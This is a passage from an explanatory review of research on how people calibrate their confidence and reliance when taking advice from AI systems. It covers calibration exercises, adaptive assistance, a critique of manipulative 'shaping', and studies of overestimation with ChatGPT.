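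Together, these effects could do harm even if people learned to judge their own accuracy perfectly. Suppose someone is right 55% of the time but believes they are right only 40% of the time. They defer to an AI that is right 67% of the time, which is the better choice. Learning their true accuracy alone would not change that choice. But if the tutorial also leads them to believe that the AI is right only half the time, they will start keeping their own answers when they should defer. A designer can reduce this risk by matching the AI's error rate in the tutorial to its error rate in the real task.

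This probably didn't happen in the experiment. If either explanation were right, underestimators should have followed the AI less after the tutorial, but they switched to its answer about as often as before (47% and 48%). They agreed with it in 68% of their final answers before the tutorial and 70% after it. Their results got worse although they used the AI about as much, as we would expect if they had been lucky the first time.

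The fall in the share of right answers they kept, from 72% to 30%, is also hard to interpret. The AI gave wrong advice on only two questions per batch, and many people must have got both wrong at first, so they had no right answer to keep. The test statistics in Kuiper's thesis imply that the analysis still included these people, apparently with a score of zero. Some of the fall may therefore reflect worse first answers rather than a greater willingness to follow bad advice.

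### Training people to find the AI's errors

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 experiment directly, but the same research group later tried a different kind of training. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on eight out of ten. Between two batches of ten reviews, most participants practised "debugging" the AI on eight others. They corrected the words it had highlighted as evidence, said whether its advice was right and received feedback. A control group judged the same eight reviews in the normal way.

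The AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews, again far more often than in the real task. After the training, people switched to its answer in 28% of disagreements, down from 34%, and their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. People who saw the AI's worst examples first had the clearest drop, taking correct advice 29% of the time instead of 43%. But when the researchers compared all the groups, including the controls, they found no significant differences, so the training may not have caused the decline.

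This experiment is evidence against the idea that poor self-assessment is usually the main problem. Participants thought the AI had been right on about 5.8 reviews out of ten, when it had been right on 8. They estimated their own final scores at about 6.5, and the true average was 6.4. They got those scores with the AI's help, so the estimates don't show what they thought of their unaided ability. But they did underrate the AI, and teaching them about their own mistakes would not have corrected that.

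### Teaching what each side does well

*Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that includes both experiments, still describes the 2023 tutorial as effective against the Dunning-Kruger effect, but warns that accurate self-assessment does not necessarily lead to appropriate reliance. It recommends that tutorials cover the strengths as well as the weaknesses of both the user and the AI, and avoid giving a bad first impression of the AI. It also suggests a dashboard showing how people and the AI differ across tasks.

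Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had already built similar training in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. They first collected people's answers without the AI and recorded when people chose to use it. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar cases in which people would have done better by using the AI either more or less often. A language model described each group, and new users learned these descriptions as rules before starting work. A card also showed them how well people and the AI performed.

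Automatically written rules solved a problem from the team's earlier research, where users had to work out for themselves in which cases the AI was strong or weak. Only half of the users described these cases correctly, and those who did performed significantly better than the rest.

The new training raised accuracy by 5.2% when people looked for traffic lights in blurred or noisy road images. On multiple-choice questions from a wide range of subjects, it had no effect, and showing people the recommendations without any training made their results worse. Mozannar and colleagues did not test whether the training changed people's self-assessment. The training may not need to change it, since a user can follow a rule about when to use the AI without knowing how accurate they are. However, the rules come from other people's answers, so they may be wrong for a user whose strengths are unusual.

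## Exercises that correct confidence in single answers

The logic-question tutorial aimed to correct people's estimates of their total score. Ma and colleagues object that people accept or reject AI advice one case at a time, and someone who knows their average accuracy exactly may still not know which of their answers to give up. They designed three exercises to correct people's confidence in each answer, and tested one of them with an AI.

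If the AI also reports its confidence in each answer, a person who disagrees with it should follow whichever of the two is more confident, just as they would follow whichever is more accurate on average. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time when they say "70%", and the AI is right 60% of the time when it reports 60%. If their errors are independent, the person is right in 0.28 / 0.46, or 61%, of their disagreements and should keep their answer. But this rule works only if both confidence figures are accurate. Someone who says "70%" when they are really guessing will also keep their answer, even though the AI will be right in 60% of those disagreements.

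Ma and colleagues label each answer a person gives as a match or a mismatch between confidence and correctness. Confident wrong answers and unsure right answers are mismatches, and all others are matches. They label the AI's answers the same way.

### How the exercises work

As in Ma and colleagues' first study, people predicted from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave their confidence on a slider from 50% to 100%.

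In "Think the Opposite", people make a prediction and then question it before stating their confidence. They name the features of the profile that could support the other answer, then suppose their prediction is wrong and give the most likely reason. The idea comes from the "pre-mortem", in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. People tend to notice evidence for what they already believe, so looking for evidence against it should make them less sure when that evidence is strong. The exercise doesn't require known answers, so people can do it on real cases.

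In "Thinking in Bets", each person starts with 200 coins and can bet up to 10 on each prediction before giving their confidence. They win the amount they bet if the prediction is right and lose it if it's wrong. At the end, they exchange the coins for money at 200 to the dollar. The computer hides the balance during the task, because people could use it to work out which answers were right.

These payoffs do not reward accurate confidence. Someone who is right with probability *p* and bets *b* coins gains *b*(2*p* − 1) coins on average, which increases with *b* whenever *p* is above one half. A person who wants as many coins as possible should therefore bet all 10, whether they are 55% or 95% sure. A designer could fix this by charging a fee of *b*²/20 coins for each bet, win or lose. The best bet would then be 10(2*p* − 1) coins, which is 0 at 50%, 5 at 75% and 10 at 100%.

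Scoring people with a rule that rewards accurate probabilities may not be enough to improve their calibration. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) compared two kinds of training. One group learned the right answers. The other also got a score from such a rule after each answer, and learned at the end of each block whether they were overconfident or underconfident overall. Neither group's calibration improved.

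The third exercise, "Calibration Status Feedback", takes place before the real task and needs cases with known answers. Ma and colleagues used 20. After each prediction, the person sees the right answer and one of three labels: "match", "over-confident" or "under-confident". A bar of coloured blocks shows the labels so far. At the end, the person sees the share of each label, their accuracy, their average confidence and a verdict, for example that they tend to be overconfident. A chart also shows their accuracy in each of five groups of answers, sorted by confidence, beside a chart of perfect calibration. They get no more feedback during the real task.

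Anyone who builds this exercise has to choose a cut-off for high confidence. Ma and colleagues divided the AI's scores at 75%, the middle of the scale, which would also be a reasonable cut-off for people. But the labels can mislead people at any cut-off. Someone who is right 60% of the time and always says "60%" is perfectly calibrated, yet over 20 answers they will typically get 12 "under-confident" labels and 8 matches. If they always say "90%", they will typically get 12 matches and 8 "over-confident" labels. Someone trying to collect matches will therefore learn to report high confidence in every answer.

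The final chart can correct this impression, but it spreads 20 answers over five groups, so luck alone can move the results far from perfect calibration. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), researchers often need 100 or more answers to estimate one person's miscalibration.

### Results without an AI

In their second study, Ma and colleagues randomly assigned 241 people to one of the three exercises or to a control group. Nobody had AI advice. Everyone first predicted ten incomes without learning the answers, and the groups did not differ significantly at this stage. They then predicted 20 more. During these 20 predictions, one group argued the opposite and another placed bets. The feedback group did its exercise on 20 extra cases beforehand and then worked without help, like the 62 people in the control group.

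| Exercise | People | ECE compared with the control group | Accuracy compared with the control group | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing the opposite | 57 | lower | higher | more complex and mentally demanding |
| Betting | 67 | no significant difference | higher | no worse |
| Feedback | 55 | lower | higher | no worse |

People were poor judges of whether they needed the exercises. Those who had argued the opposite or received feedback rated their own confidence as less appropriate than the control group rated theirs, even though the control group had the worst ECE.

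Higher accuracy probably explains part of the fall in ECE. If overconfident people get more answers right but report the same confidence as before, their ECE falls even though they judge themselves no differently. The betting group also became more accurate without a significant fall in ECE, so accuracy may not be the whole explanation. But the shares of overconfident and underconfident answers did not differ significantly between the groups, and Ma and colleagues did not measure discrimination, so the study does not show that anyone got better at recognising which of their answers were wrong.

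The evidence is clearest for arguing the opposite, because the people who did it got no extra practice with right answers. However, Ma and colleagues measured their confidence while they were still doing the exercise, so the benefit might disappear once they stopped. Ma and colleagues chose feedback for their next study because it had lowered ECE without making the task more unpleasant.

### Results with an AI

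The third study used two-stage decisions, and its 117 participants saw the AI's confidence along with each prediction. The AI was right 75% of the time. Before the main task, 57 participants did the feedback exercise, while the other 60 saw only a few demonstration cases.

The feedback group had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) before seeing the AI's advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they went with whichever of the two was more confident more often than the other group did. They also under-relied on the AI less and got more final answers right. But over-reliance did not change significantly, and neither did accuracy on cases where people initially disagreed with the AI.

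The feedback group had also practised on 20 more cases and learned the right answers. They were right 78% of the time before seeing any advice, which was significantly more often than the other group and slightly more often than the AI. Their final accuracy was not significantly higher, so the AI's advice probably added little. Ma and colleagues suggest that the exercise made people think more carefully. People may also have learned which facts predict income.

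Greater skill could also explain the fall in under-reliance, because Ma and colleagues' measure falls when people get more answers right on their own, even if they ignore the AI. Accuracy after disagreements with the AI, which Ma and colleagues point out depends less on skill, did not improve. The best evidence that people used advice differently is that they more often followed whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI.

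Following the more confident side led the feedback group to make more errors than the other group when the AI's confidence was mismatched (high for a wrong answer or low for a correct one), and fewer when it was matched. If the cases had the same make-up as those in the first study, the AI was right on nine of the ten cases where it was confident and on six of the ten where it was not. Its confidence was therefore matched in 13 cases and mismatched in 7, and six of those 7 were correct answers given with about 60% confidence.

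Many of these errors probably came from following a good rule. A person who is 75% confident, and right 75% of the time at that level, should keep their answer when an AI at 60% disagrees. They will be right in two-thirds of those disagreements and wrong in the other third, where the AI was right but unsure. Ma and colleagues sensibly recommend checking the AI's calibration before correcting people's confidence, but errors of this kind will occur even with a perfectly calibrated AI.

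### The same exercise in another study

Cau and Spano used the same task and almost the same feedback exercise, with less encouraging results. Their first study classified about nine in ten people as overconfident. It counted people as well calibrated if their average confidence was within 5 percentage points of their accuracy, which is a strict standard for 20 answers. Someone whose average confidence and true accuracy were both 70% would meet it only about 53% of the time, because their score depends partly on luck.

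In the second study, 159 people did the exercise with 20 cases and learned whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated overall. They then predicted 20 more incomes. A third worked alone, a third had two-stage AI advice, and a third had "personalized" AI help that depended on their results in the exercise. The table compares the exercise with the main task.

| Help in the main task | Accuracy | ECE | People classed as overconfident |
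|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% → 60.4% | 0.19 → 0.19 | 42 → 44 of 53 |
| Two-stage AI advice | 62.9% → 70.3% | 0.19 → 0.09 | 49 → 25 of 53 |
| Personalized AI | 60.7% → 67.1% | 0.22 → 0.13 | 49 → 34 of 53 |

Telling people that they were overconfident did not seem to help those who then worked alone. In the main task, both groups with AI help were significantly more accurate than the group without it, but only the group with two-stage advice had a significantly lower ECE.

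That group improved largely by agreeing with the AI. Their expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.16 on their first answers to 0.09 after they saw the advice, partly because they adopted the AI's confidence as well as its predictions. Among the 49 people in the group who had been overconfident in the exercise, final answers matched the AI's on 89% of the cases it got right and 86% of those it got wrong. They would have given some of those wrong answers without the advice, but they were clearly not picking out the AI's mistakes.

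Cau and Spano describe this agreement with the AI as excessive. Agreeing was still a good choice for people who were right only about 62% of the time, since the AI was right 75% of the time. They would have done better by agreeing with it on every case. The advice made them more accurate and better calibrated, but this does not mean they understood their own ability any better.

### Personalized AI help

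For the third group, Cau and Spano compared each person's accuracy and average confidence during the exercise with the AI's, and used the result to decide when and how to show that person advice.

| Result of the exercise | People | When the AI was confident | When the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, and more confident than the AI | 46 | advice shown immediately | person answered first, then saw the advice |
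| Overconfident, but less confident than the AI | 3 | advice shown immediately | no advice |
| Well calibrated, and about as confident as the AI or less | 3 | system chose the more confident answer | system chose the more confident answer |
| Well calibrated, and better than the AI | 1 | no advice | no advice |

Cau and Spano showed the advice immediately to make use of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. They expected overconfident people to dismiss advice after committing to an answer, so they showed it first when the AI was most likely to be right. They hoped that seeing the AI give a different answer when its confidence was low would reduce people's overconfidence.

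The personalized group was 6.7 points more accurate than the group without AI but 3.2 points less accurate than the group with ordinary two-stage advice, though this second difference could easily be chance. Since 46 of the 53 people got the same treatment, the experiment mostly compared two ways of showing advice and provides little evidence on whether adapting the advice to each person helps.

### Why the results differ

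Ma and colleagues compared people who had done the exercise with people who had not, on the same cases. Everyone in Cau and Spano's second study did the exercise, so they could only compare people's results during it with their results on a new set of cases. The AI was about as accurate and as confident on both sets, but the new cases may have been harder for people, which could have hidden a benefit. The unchanged scores are therefore weaker evidence against the exercise than they appear.

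The choice of cases may also explain why accuracy differed so much between the two studies. After the exercise, people working alone were right 78% of the time in Ma and colleagues' study and 60% of the time in Cau and Spano's. Both teams took their cases from the same dataset, in which about three-quarters of people earned $50,000 or less. Ma and colleagues tried to preserve that distribution, while Cau and Spano chose ten people who earned more than $50,000 and ten who didn't. If most of the people in Ma and colleagues' cases were low earners, participants could have learned from the 20 answers to predict a low income more often, which wouldn't have helped in Cau and Spano's study. This explanation is a guess, but researchers could check it by counting the high earners in Ma and colleagues' cases.

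Ma and colleagues' feedback group also switched to the AI's answer less often, in 27% of disagreements, compared with 59% for the overconfident people who received two-stage advice in Cau and Spano's study. Both rates make some sense, since the first group was about as accurate as the AI and the second was much less accurate than the AI.

### Separating practice from feedback on confidence

Ma and colleagues' last study cannot show whether the labels and chart have any effect beyond that of practice. That would have required a third group who worked through the same 20 practice cases and saw the right answers, but received no information about their confidence. No experiment with AI advice seems to have included such a group, though some experiments on other tasks do give people equal practice.

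*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, by Carpenter and colleagues, describes eight training sessions on a visual task. One group received feedback on their performance, and the other on how well their confidence matched it. Both groups did the task about equally well, but only the second group's confidence became more closely related to their performance. The improvement also carried over to a memory task they had not practised, although other researchers have since criticised these findings. Eight sessions is far more training than the single round of 20 cases in the income studies.

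In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, published in November 2026, 300 beginners all got the same practice, and only the information about confidence differed. They estimated the probability that a pictured white blood cell was a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw the prediction of an AI that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged new cells without feedback or AI.

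One group saw only the AI's answers. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%. The last saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given how accurate it was. Practice with right answers made all three groups about 3 or 4 percentage points more accurate, but only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their expected calibration error fell by 0.046.

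Even the people who saw the cautious probabilities mostly made less extreme judgments overall, rather than learning which cells were difficult. Their ability to tell blasts from other cells improved no more than in the other groups. Stone and Opel's students had changed in the same way after seeing their own records.

Neither experiment measured whether better calibration led people to use help more sensibly. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) did, though the help was reminders, not an AI. Participants dragged numbered circles off a screen in order and had to remember to drag some of them to a particular edge. For each of these circles they placed correctly, they earned 10 points if they relied on memory, or between 2 and 9 points if they used reminders. Someone who remembers 60% of the circles unaided and 100% with reminders should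 use reminders only when each circle is then worth more than 6 points.

In the first experiment, 164 people did five practice rounds. Half of them predicted their score before each round and afterwards learned their actual score and whether they had overestimated or underestimated themselves. The others did the same rounds without predictions or feedback. Everyone then estimated how well they would do in the main task. The average error was 16 points with feedback and 26 without it.

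Most people had too little confidence in their memory and used reminders too often. Without feedback, they started using reminders at about 5.1 points on average, when they should have waited until 6.7. With feedback, this gap shrank from 1.6 points to 0.8. A second experiment with 416 people found the same pattern, and also found that making predictions without receiving feedback did not help.

However, better calibration does not always change what people do. In *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, an earlier experiment by Engeler and Gilbert, similar feedback over nine rounds improved people's estimates but not their use of reminders. Ngai and Gilbert's later experiment added a £1 bonus for the top half of scorers, which gave people a reason to act on what they had learned, and measured reminder use more precisely.

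The reminder task is easier than deciding whether to trust an AI. Reminders worked about 97% of the time, so participants only needed to know how good their memory was overall. A person using an AI that is right 75% of the time has to know which of their own answers are likely to be wrong. None of these experiments shows that a short exercise can teach this.

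## Letting the system estimate when the user is likely to be right

A designer could have the system estimate the user's chance of being right on each case and compare it with the AI's, instead of teaching people to recognise their own wrong answers. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on the income task in *Who Should I Trust*, a year before the same lead author's experiments with betting and calibration feedback. They did not use people's own confidence as the estimate because a small preliminary study had found it unrelated to accuracy.

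### How the estimate works

People tend to treat similar cases in similar ways, so a user's success on similar past cases should help predict whether they will be right on a new one. But new users have answered too few cases for this to work. Ma and colleagues therefore built a model of how each user decides and checked how well it did on cases the user had never seen.

The user first predicts 20 incomes alone, without learning the answers. A program fits a decision tree to these predictions and turns it into rules, such as "if the person is married and has a degree, predict a high income". The user then edits the rules, with a button that shows how many of their earlier answers a rule contradicts. For each new profile, the system finds the ten most similar people in the AI's training data, whose true incomes are on record, and applies the user's rules to them. The estimate is

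chance of being right = average over the ten cases of [*w* × (1 if the rules are right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − *w*) × 0.5], where *w* = 2 / (2 + distance).

The distance measures how much a past case differs from the new one. A very similar case gets a weight *w* close to 1, while a very different one gets a weight close to 0 and counts as roughly a 50% chance that the user is right.

Suppose four of the ten cases are at a distance of 0.5, which gives them a weight of 0.8, and six are at a distance of 2, which gives them a weight of 0.5. The user's rules are right on two of the four closer cases and four of the six farther ones. A closer case adds 0.9 if the rules are right and 0.1 if they are wrong, while a farther case adds 0.75 or 0.25. The total is 1.8 + 0.2 + 3.0 + 0.5 = 5.5, which divided by the ten cases gives the user an estimated 55% chance of being right. If the AI is 60% confident,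 the system favours the AI. A system that used only the AI's confidence, and told users to rely on themselves whenever it was below 70%, would have favoured the user.

A single case can change the result, however. If the rules had been right on one more of the closer cases, the estimate would have been 63%, and the system would have favoured the user. The formula also pulls the user's figure towards 50% without doing the same to the AI's. If a user's rules were right on all ten cases, each at a distance of 2, the estimate would be only 75%, and the system would favour an AI that was 80% confident.

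Ma and colleagues checked the method with 30 people, who went through these steps and then predicted 20 more incomes alone. The edited rules matched 81% of these later answers. People whose estimated chance of being right was higher on average were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.48). To test the estimates on individual cases, the researchers looked at those that only the person or only the AI got right. The system favoured whichever was right in 76% of these cases, compared with 67% for the rule based on the AI's confidence alone. Guessing would have been right about half the time, since people and the AI were about equally accurate.

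### Three ways to use the estimate

In the main experiment, 293 people predicted 20 incomes alone, edited their rules and predicted 20 more. Ma and colleagues analysed the 289 who passed the attention checks. The AI was right 70% of the time. One group worked without it, and another saw its advice and confidence. The other three groups got help that depended on the estimates:

- The display group saw the AI's advice with both estimates side by side, and a sentence saying who was more likely to be right.
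- In the changed-order group, people had to answer before seeing the advice if the system favoured them. If it favoured the AI, they saw the advice immediately.
- In the hidden-advice group, people always saw an explanation of which facts had influenced the AI, but they saw its answer only when the system favoured the AI.

| Help | People | Final accuracy | Difference from AI's confidence alone |
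|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 72.1% | |
| AI's advice and confidence | 59 | 72.0% | |
| Both estimates displayed | 59 | 75.8% | p = 0.078 |
| Changed order | 56 | 76.7% | p = 0.027 |
| Hidden advice | 56 | 75.4% | p = 0.078 |

All three groups did better than people or the AI alone, but only the group with the changed order did significantly better than people who were shown the AI's confidence. The improvement came from people agreeing with the AI's wrong answers less often when the system changed the order or hid some of the advice, while agreeing with its right answers about as often as before. By contrast, the later feedback exercise reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance. When the AI was unsure but right, people who had some advice hidden did worse than those who always saw its advice and confidence.

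It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the estimates. Having to answer first could reduce over-reliance even if the system chose those cases at random, and the experiment had no group with a random order to test this. The display group always saw the advice immediately, so its higher accuracy would be better evidence for the estimates, but it could be due to chance.

Users might also have done as well with a much simpler rule, taking the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 70% and otherwise keeping their own. That would give 76 correct answers out of 100, about the same as the best group achieved. People working alone were right on about 80% of the cases the AI got right, which implies that they were right on about 54% of the others. Out of 100 cases, both would be right on 56, only the AI on 14 and only the person on 16. Always choosing the correct answer when only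 one of them has it would therefore give 86. If the system favours the correct answer in 76% of those 30 cases, always following it would give 79. These figures are rough because they combine two sets of participants, but they suggest that modelling each user added little beyond what a rule based on the AI's confidence could have achieved.

### Objections to estimating users' ability

Some people did not believe the system could estimate how good they were. In the display group, 23% doubted the estimates, 25% ignored them, and 32% followed whichever answer, their own or the AI's, had the higher estimate. Ma and colleagues suggest explaining the method more clearly. Designers could also show users the ten similar cases so they can see where their rules failed.

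People in the changed-order group found the estimate of their ability more acceptable than people who saw it as a number did. But users can't challenge an estimate they can't see. Ma and colleagues showed the AI's answer first to take advantage of anchoring. If the system underrates a user, it will push them towards wrong advice in cases they could have handled alone, and they may not notice. Telling users why the order changes, and letting them answer first whenever they like, would reduce this risk, though it might also weaken the effect.

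The method also needs known outcomes for the similar cases, as a side-by-side record does, though not for the user's 20 practice answers. Simple rules suit a profile with five facts better than an image or a long text, and some users decide by intuition that they can't write down as rules. Ma and colleagues' model also stayed fixed after the practice cases, although users improve with experience.

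Ma and colleagues did not test whether people judged themselves better after the estimates were removed. Displaying the estimates could have taught users something about their weak areas, and a few said it made them question their ability. The other two designs gave users no figures to learn from. They were ways to improve people's decisions without correcting their self-assessment.

### Systems that adapt to skill, reliance or trust

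Later systems have mostly adapted to other characteristics of the user, either alone or combined with skill. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a program that learned from 142 people's earlier decisions which kind of help worked best in each situation. The task was to choose the better of two sets of exercises for an imaginary person. The program took account of how well the user had done on similar questions, how much they enjoyed hard thinking and whether the AI was right. It could show the AI's answer with an explanation, show only the explanation, let the user ask for help or give no help.

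In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the version designed to maximise accuracy did better than always showing the AI's answer and an explanation. In the second experiment, people who enjoyed hard thinking less answered correctly 77% of the time with this version, compared with 73% for the AI alone. Harvard's engineering school says the system takes the AI's confidence into account, but in the experiments the program had data on whether the AI's answer was right, and it often gave no help when the answer was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and a real system would probably gain less.

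People did not get better at judging their own progress either. In the second experiment, those who enjoyed hard thinking felt they had learned more with the accuracy version than with a version designed to teach them, but tests without the AI showed no significant difference. Good help may make people overestimate their own skill.

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, estimated how readily each user accepted bad advice. People had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines for imaginary aliens by solving logic puzzles. Now and then, the system deliberately gave wrong advice on an easy puzzle. Two of these "probe questions" were enough to tell, with 92% accuracy, whether someone was in the half of participants who over-relied more. (Here over-reliance includes any final answer that matched a wrong or second-best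 recommendation, even if the person would have chosen it anyway.)

In a second experiment with 526 people, the system used two probes to identify over-reliers and then adapted its help. It hid the AI's advice from over-reliers when the AI was uncertain, which was again when it was wrong. With this help, over-reliers scored 3 points above the AI, compared with 3 points below it when they always saw the advice first and 10 points below it when the type of help was random. The other users did about as well with every kind of help, and the sample as a whole did not improve significantly.

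Swaroop and colleagues also asked people how competent they felt. Over-reliers did not feel less competent than other participants, which is evidence against the idea that underestimating themselves made them over-rely. They did report putting in less effort. The researchers did not compare how competent people felt with how accurate they were, so some over-reliers may still have underestimated themselves, but lack of effort seems a more likely cause in this task.

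Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, adapted the AI's help to how much users trusted it. After each of 30 two-stage decisions, people learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When trust was below 5, the system added reasons to believe the next piece of advice, and when trust was above 8, it added reasons to doubt it. In a test where 60 people answered science questions with advice from a language model, the added reasons were associated with higher accuracy after disagreements when trust was low or high (68%, compared with 58% without them). Both under-reliance and over-reliance were also lower with the added reasons.

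This system needs people to report their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, but none of their methods could reliably detect low or high trust. One method used the difference between the AI's and the user's accuracy so far, but this had a correlation of only 0.25 with reported trust, even though users were shown the right answers.

Other systems adapt without estimating how accurate a person is on each case. The system in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with no information about a user and learns by trial which form of support improves that person's decisions. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) describes an assistant that adjusted its answers to users' expertise while they took a timed certification exam. The users' performance improved moderately,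 but the detailed examples and explanations were less useful to non-experts, who had little time to read them.

### Setting a person's confidence

A designer could also try to move someone's confidence to whatever level leads to the best decisions. Takayanagi and colleagues propose this kind of "shaping". They predicted people's self-confidence with 67% accuracy and suggest that changing a text's sentiment might shift it. Because shaping aims to change what people do, it can conflict with calibration, which aims to make confidence accurate.

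Suppose a doctor reads 70% of a certain kind of scan correctly and an AI reads 75% correctly. She knows both figures, but she is attached to her own judgment and defers only to an AI that is at least 10 points more accurate, so she keeps her own answers and gets 70 scans out of 100 right. If the system convinces her that she is right only 60% of the time, she will defer to the AI and get 75 right, and five more patients will get the correct diagnosis because of her false belief about her own accuracy.

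The benefit to those patients is a serious argument for shaping. But the doctor's false belief will also affect her other decisions. When the AI is unavailable, she may refer patients to a colleague who is right only 65% of the time. She also can't give meaningful consent without knowing what the system is doing, and once she knows, she has good reason to ignore it.

The false belief helps only because it offsets another mistake, her reluctance to defer to the AI. If she followed whichever of the two was more accurate, the true figures would be enough. It would be better to address the reluctance directly, for example by showing her that she would get five more scans right by deferring. The hospital could also openly assign these scans to the AI. If she accepted the change, either approach would lead to the same 75 correct readings and leave her with an accurate view of her own ability.

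Srinivasan and Thomason reject using such systems to manipulate people and recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. But one of their own experiments shows how easily a designer can end up manipulating users. When trust was low, the system displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message did not reduce mistakes. When trust was high, the system openly asked people to consider the advice carefully and made them wait ten seconds before answering, which reduced over-reliance.

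## Correcting self-assessment in people who work with AI assistants

Most of the systems described so far gave advice on questions that people could answer first. A chatbot often does part of the work, so someone who asks it to solve a problem or plan an event may see a finished answer before forming their own. They then can't tell what they would have done alone. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that instant, fluent answers also remove the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to check their work.

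For someone working with a chatbot, the question "how well can I do this?" has two answers, their accuracy alone and their accuracy with its help. Their accuracy alone matters when they have to choose between their own idea and the chatbot's, or will later have to work without it, while their accuracy with help matters when they decide whether the finished work is good enough to use. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) argues that the quality of a person's work is usually a fair guide to their competence, but that AI breaks this link because a novice can now hand in work that looks like an expert's.

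### Scores and self-estimates with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people in the United States work through 20 logic problems from the law school admission test, with ChatGPT open beside each one. Participants had to message it at least once per problem. Before and after the task, they estimated how many problems they would get right with ChatGPT, how many without it, and how many ChatGPT would get right on its own.

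The table compares the average estimates with the actual scores. Nobody in this experiment worked alone, so the actual unaided score comes from the 3,543 people who solved the same problems in an earlier study by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths.

| Problems right out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Person alone | 11.6 | 11.6 | 9.5 (other people) |
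| ChatGPT alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |

People overestimated their score with ChatGPT's help by 3.5 problems, ChatGPT's own score by about 4, and their unaided score by about 2. The estimates of ChatGPT's score vary too widely for a scale that ends at 20, so a few people probably entered impossible numbers and raised the average slightly. People correctly expected to do almost as well with help as ChatGPT did alone, but they overestimated how well that was. Much of their apparent overconfidence in their own work was therefore probably overconfidence in the AI. They were also right that ChatGPT was better than they were without help, though they thought the difference was 6 problems when it was about 4.

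Participants thought they had done well in the study, which took about 40 minutes, but their opinion of their unaided ability did not change. Some may have just repeated their earlier answer. Still, this is evidence against the worry that people quickly come to mistake a chatbot's ability for their own.

The second experiment does not support the headline of Aalto University's news release about this research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Fernandes and colleagues gave the same problems to 245 people with ChatGPT and 207 without it, and promised a bonus for accurate self-estimates. The group with ChatGPT scored 13.3 and guessed 17.1, while the group without it scored 9.7 and guessed 13.6, so both overestimated themselves by just under 4 problems. They were also about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (AUC of 0.62 with ChatGPT and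 0.61 without). The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without ChatGPT and only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. But the results suggest that ChatGPT improved people's scores and left their self-assessment as poor as it would have been without it.

People can overestimate their accuracy much more when the AI is unreliable. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a 2026 experiment by Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and Walter Quattrociocchi. They asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose a language model that usually got these questions wrong. Without the AI, people were right 27% of the time and reported 30% confidence. With it, they were right 9% of the time and reported 76% confidence. The share who said "I don't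 know" fell from 44% to 3%. Paying people for accuracy raised that share to only 8% and accuracy to 16%.

Before they had access to the AI, these people judged their own ability accurately on average. Teaching them more about their own memory for films would probably not have helped, since many of them already realized they didn't know the answers. They needed to learn that the AI couldn't answer correctly either. The researchers deliberately chose questions the AI would fail, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

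### The Dunning-Kruger pattern and AI literacy

In the first experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, low scorers who used ChatGPT still overestimated themselves more than high scorers did. The 110 lowest scorers averaged 10.8 and guessed 15.3, while the 22 highest scorers all got 16 and guessed 17.7. The paper's claim that the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared with ChatGPT depends on a statistical model designed to separate a general tendency to overestimate from poor knowledge of one's own skill. In this model, a "noise" value above 1 means that low scorers judge themselves less accurately because they know their own skill less well. The value was 1.78 in the earlier sample without AI and 1.01 with ChatGPT. In the second experiment, it was 1.53 without ChatGPT and 1.13 with it.

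That change doesn't mean that less skilled people became better judges of themselves. More than half of the participants in the first experiment scored between 14 and 16, close to ChatGPT's average, and nobody scored higher. The researchers classed 59% as relying heavily on ChatGPT, based on people's descriptions of how they had worked. Often these people pasted in the question and accepted the answer, and scores obtained this way are a poor measure of a person's own skill. To find out whether ChatGPT changes the pattern, researchers would first have to measure people's unaided skill on a separate set of problems.

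In Fernandes and colleagues' two experiments, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their logic scores slightly more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20, and scored no better. These correlations account for only about 4% of the differences between people in overestimation. Because people rated their own technical understanding, the result may only mean that those who think highly of their technical knowledge also think highly of their logic scores. The result is a reason to doubt that a general course on AI would correct self-assessment, but the experiments did not test a course.

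### Confidence that follows the AI's
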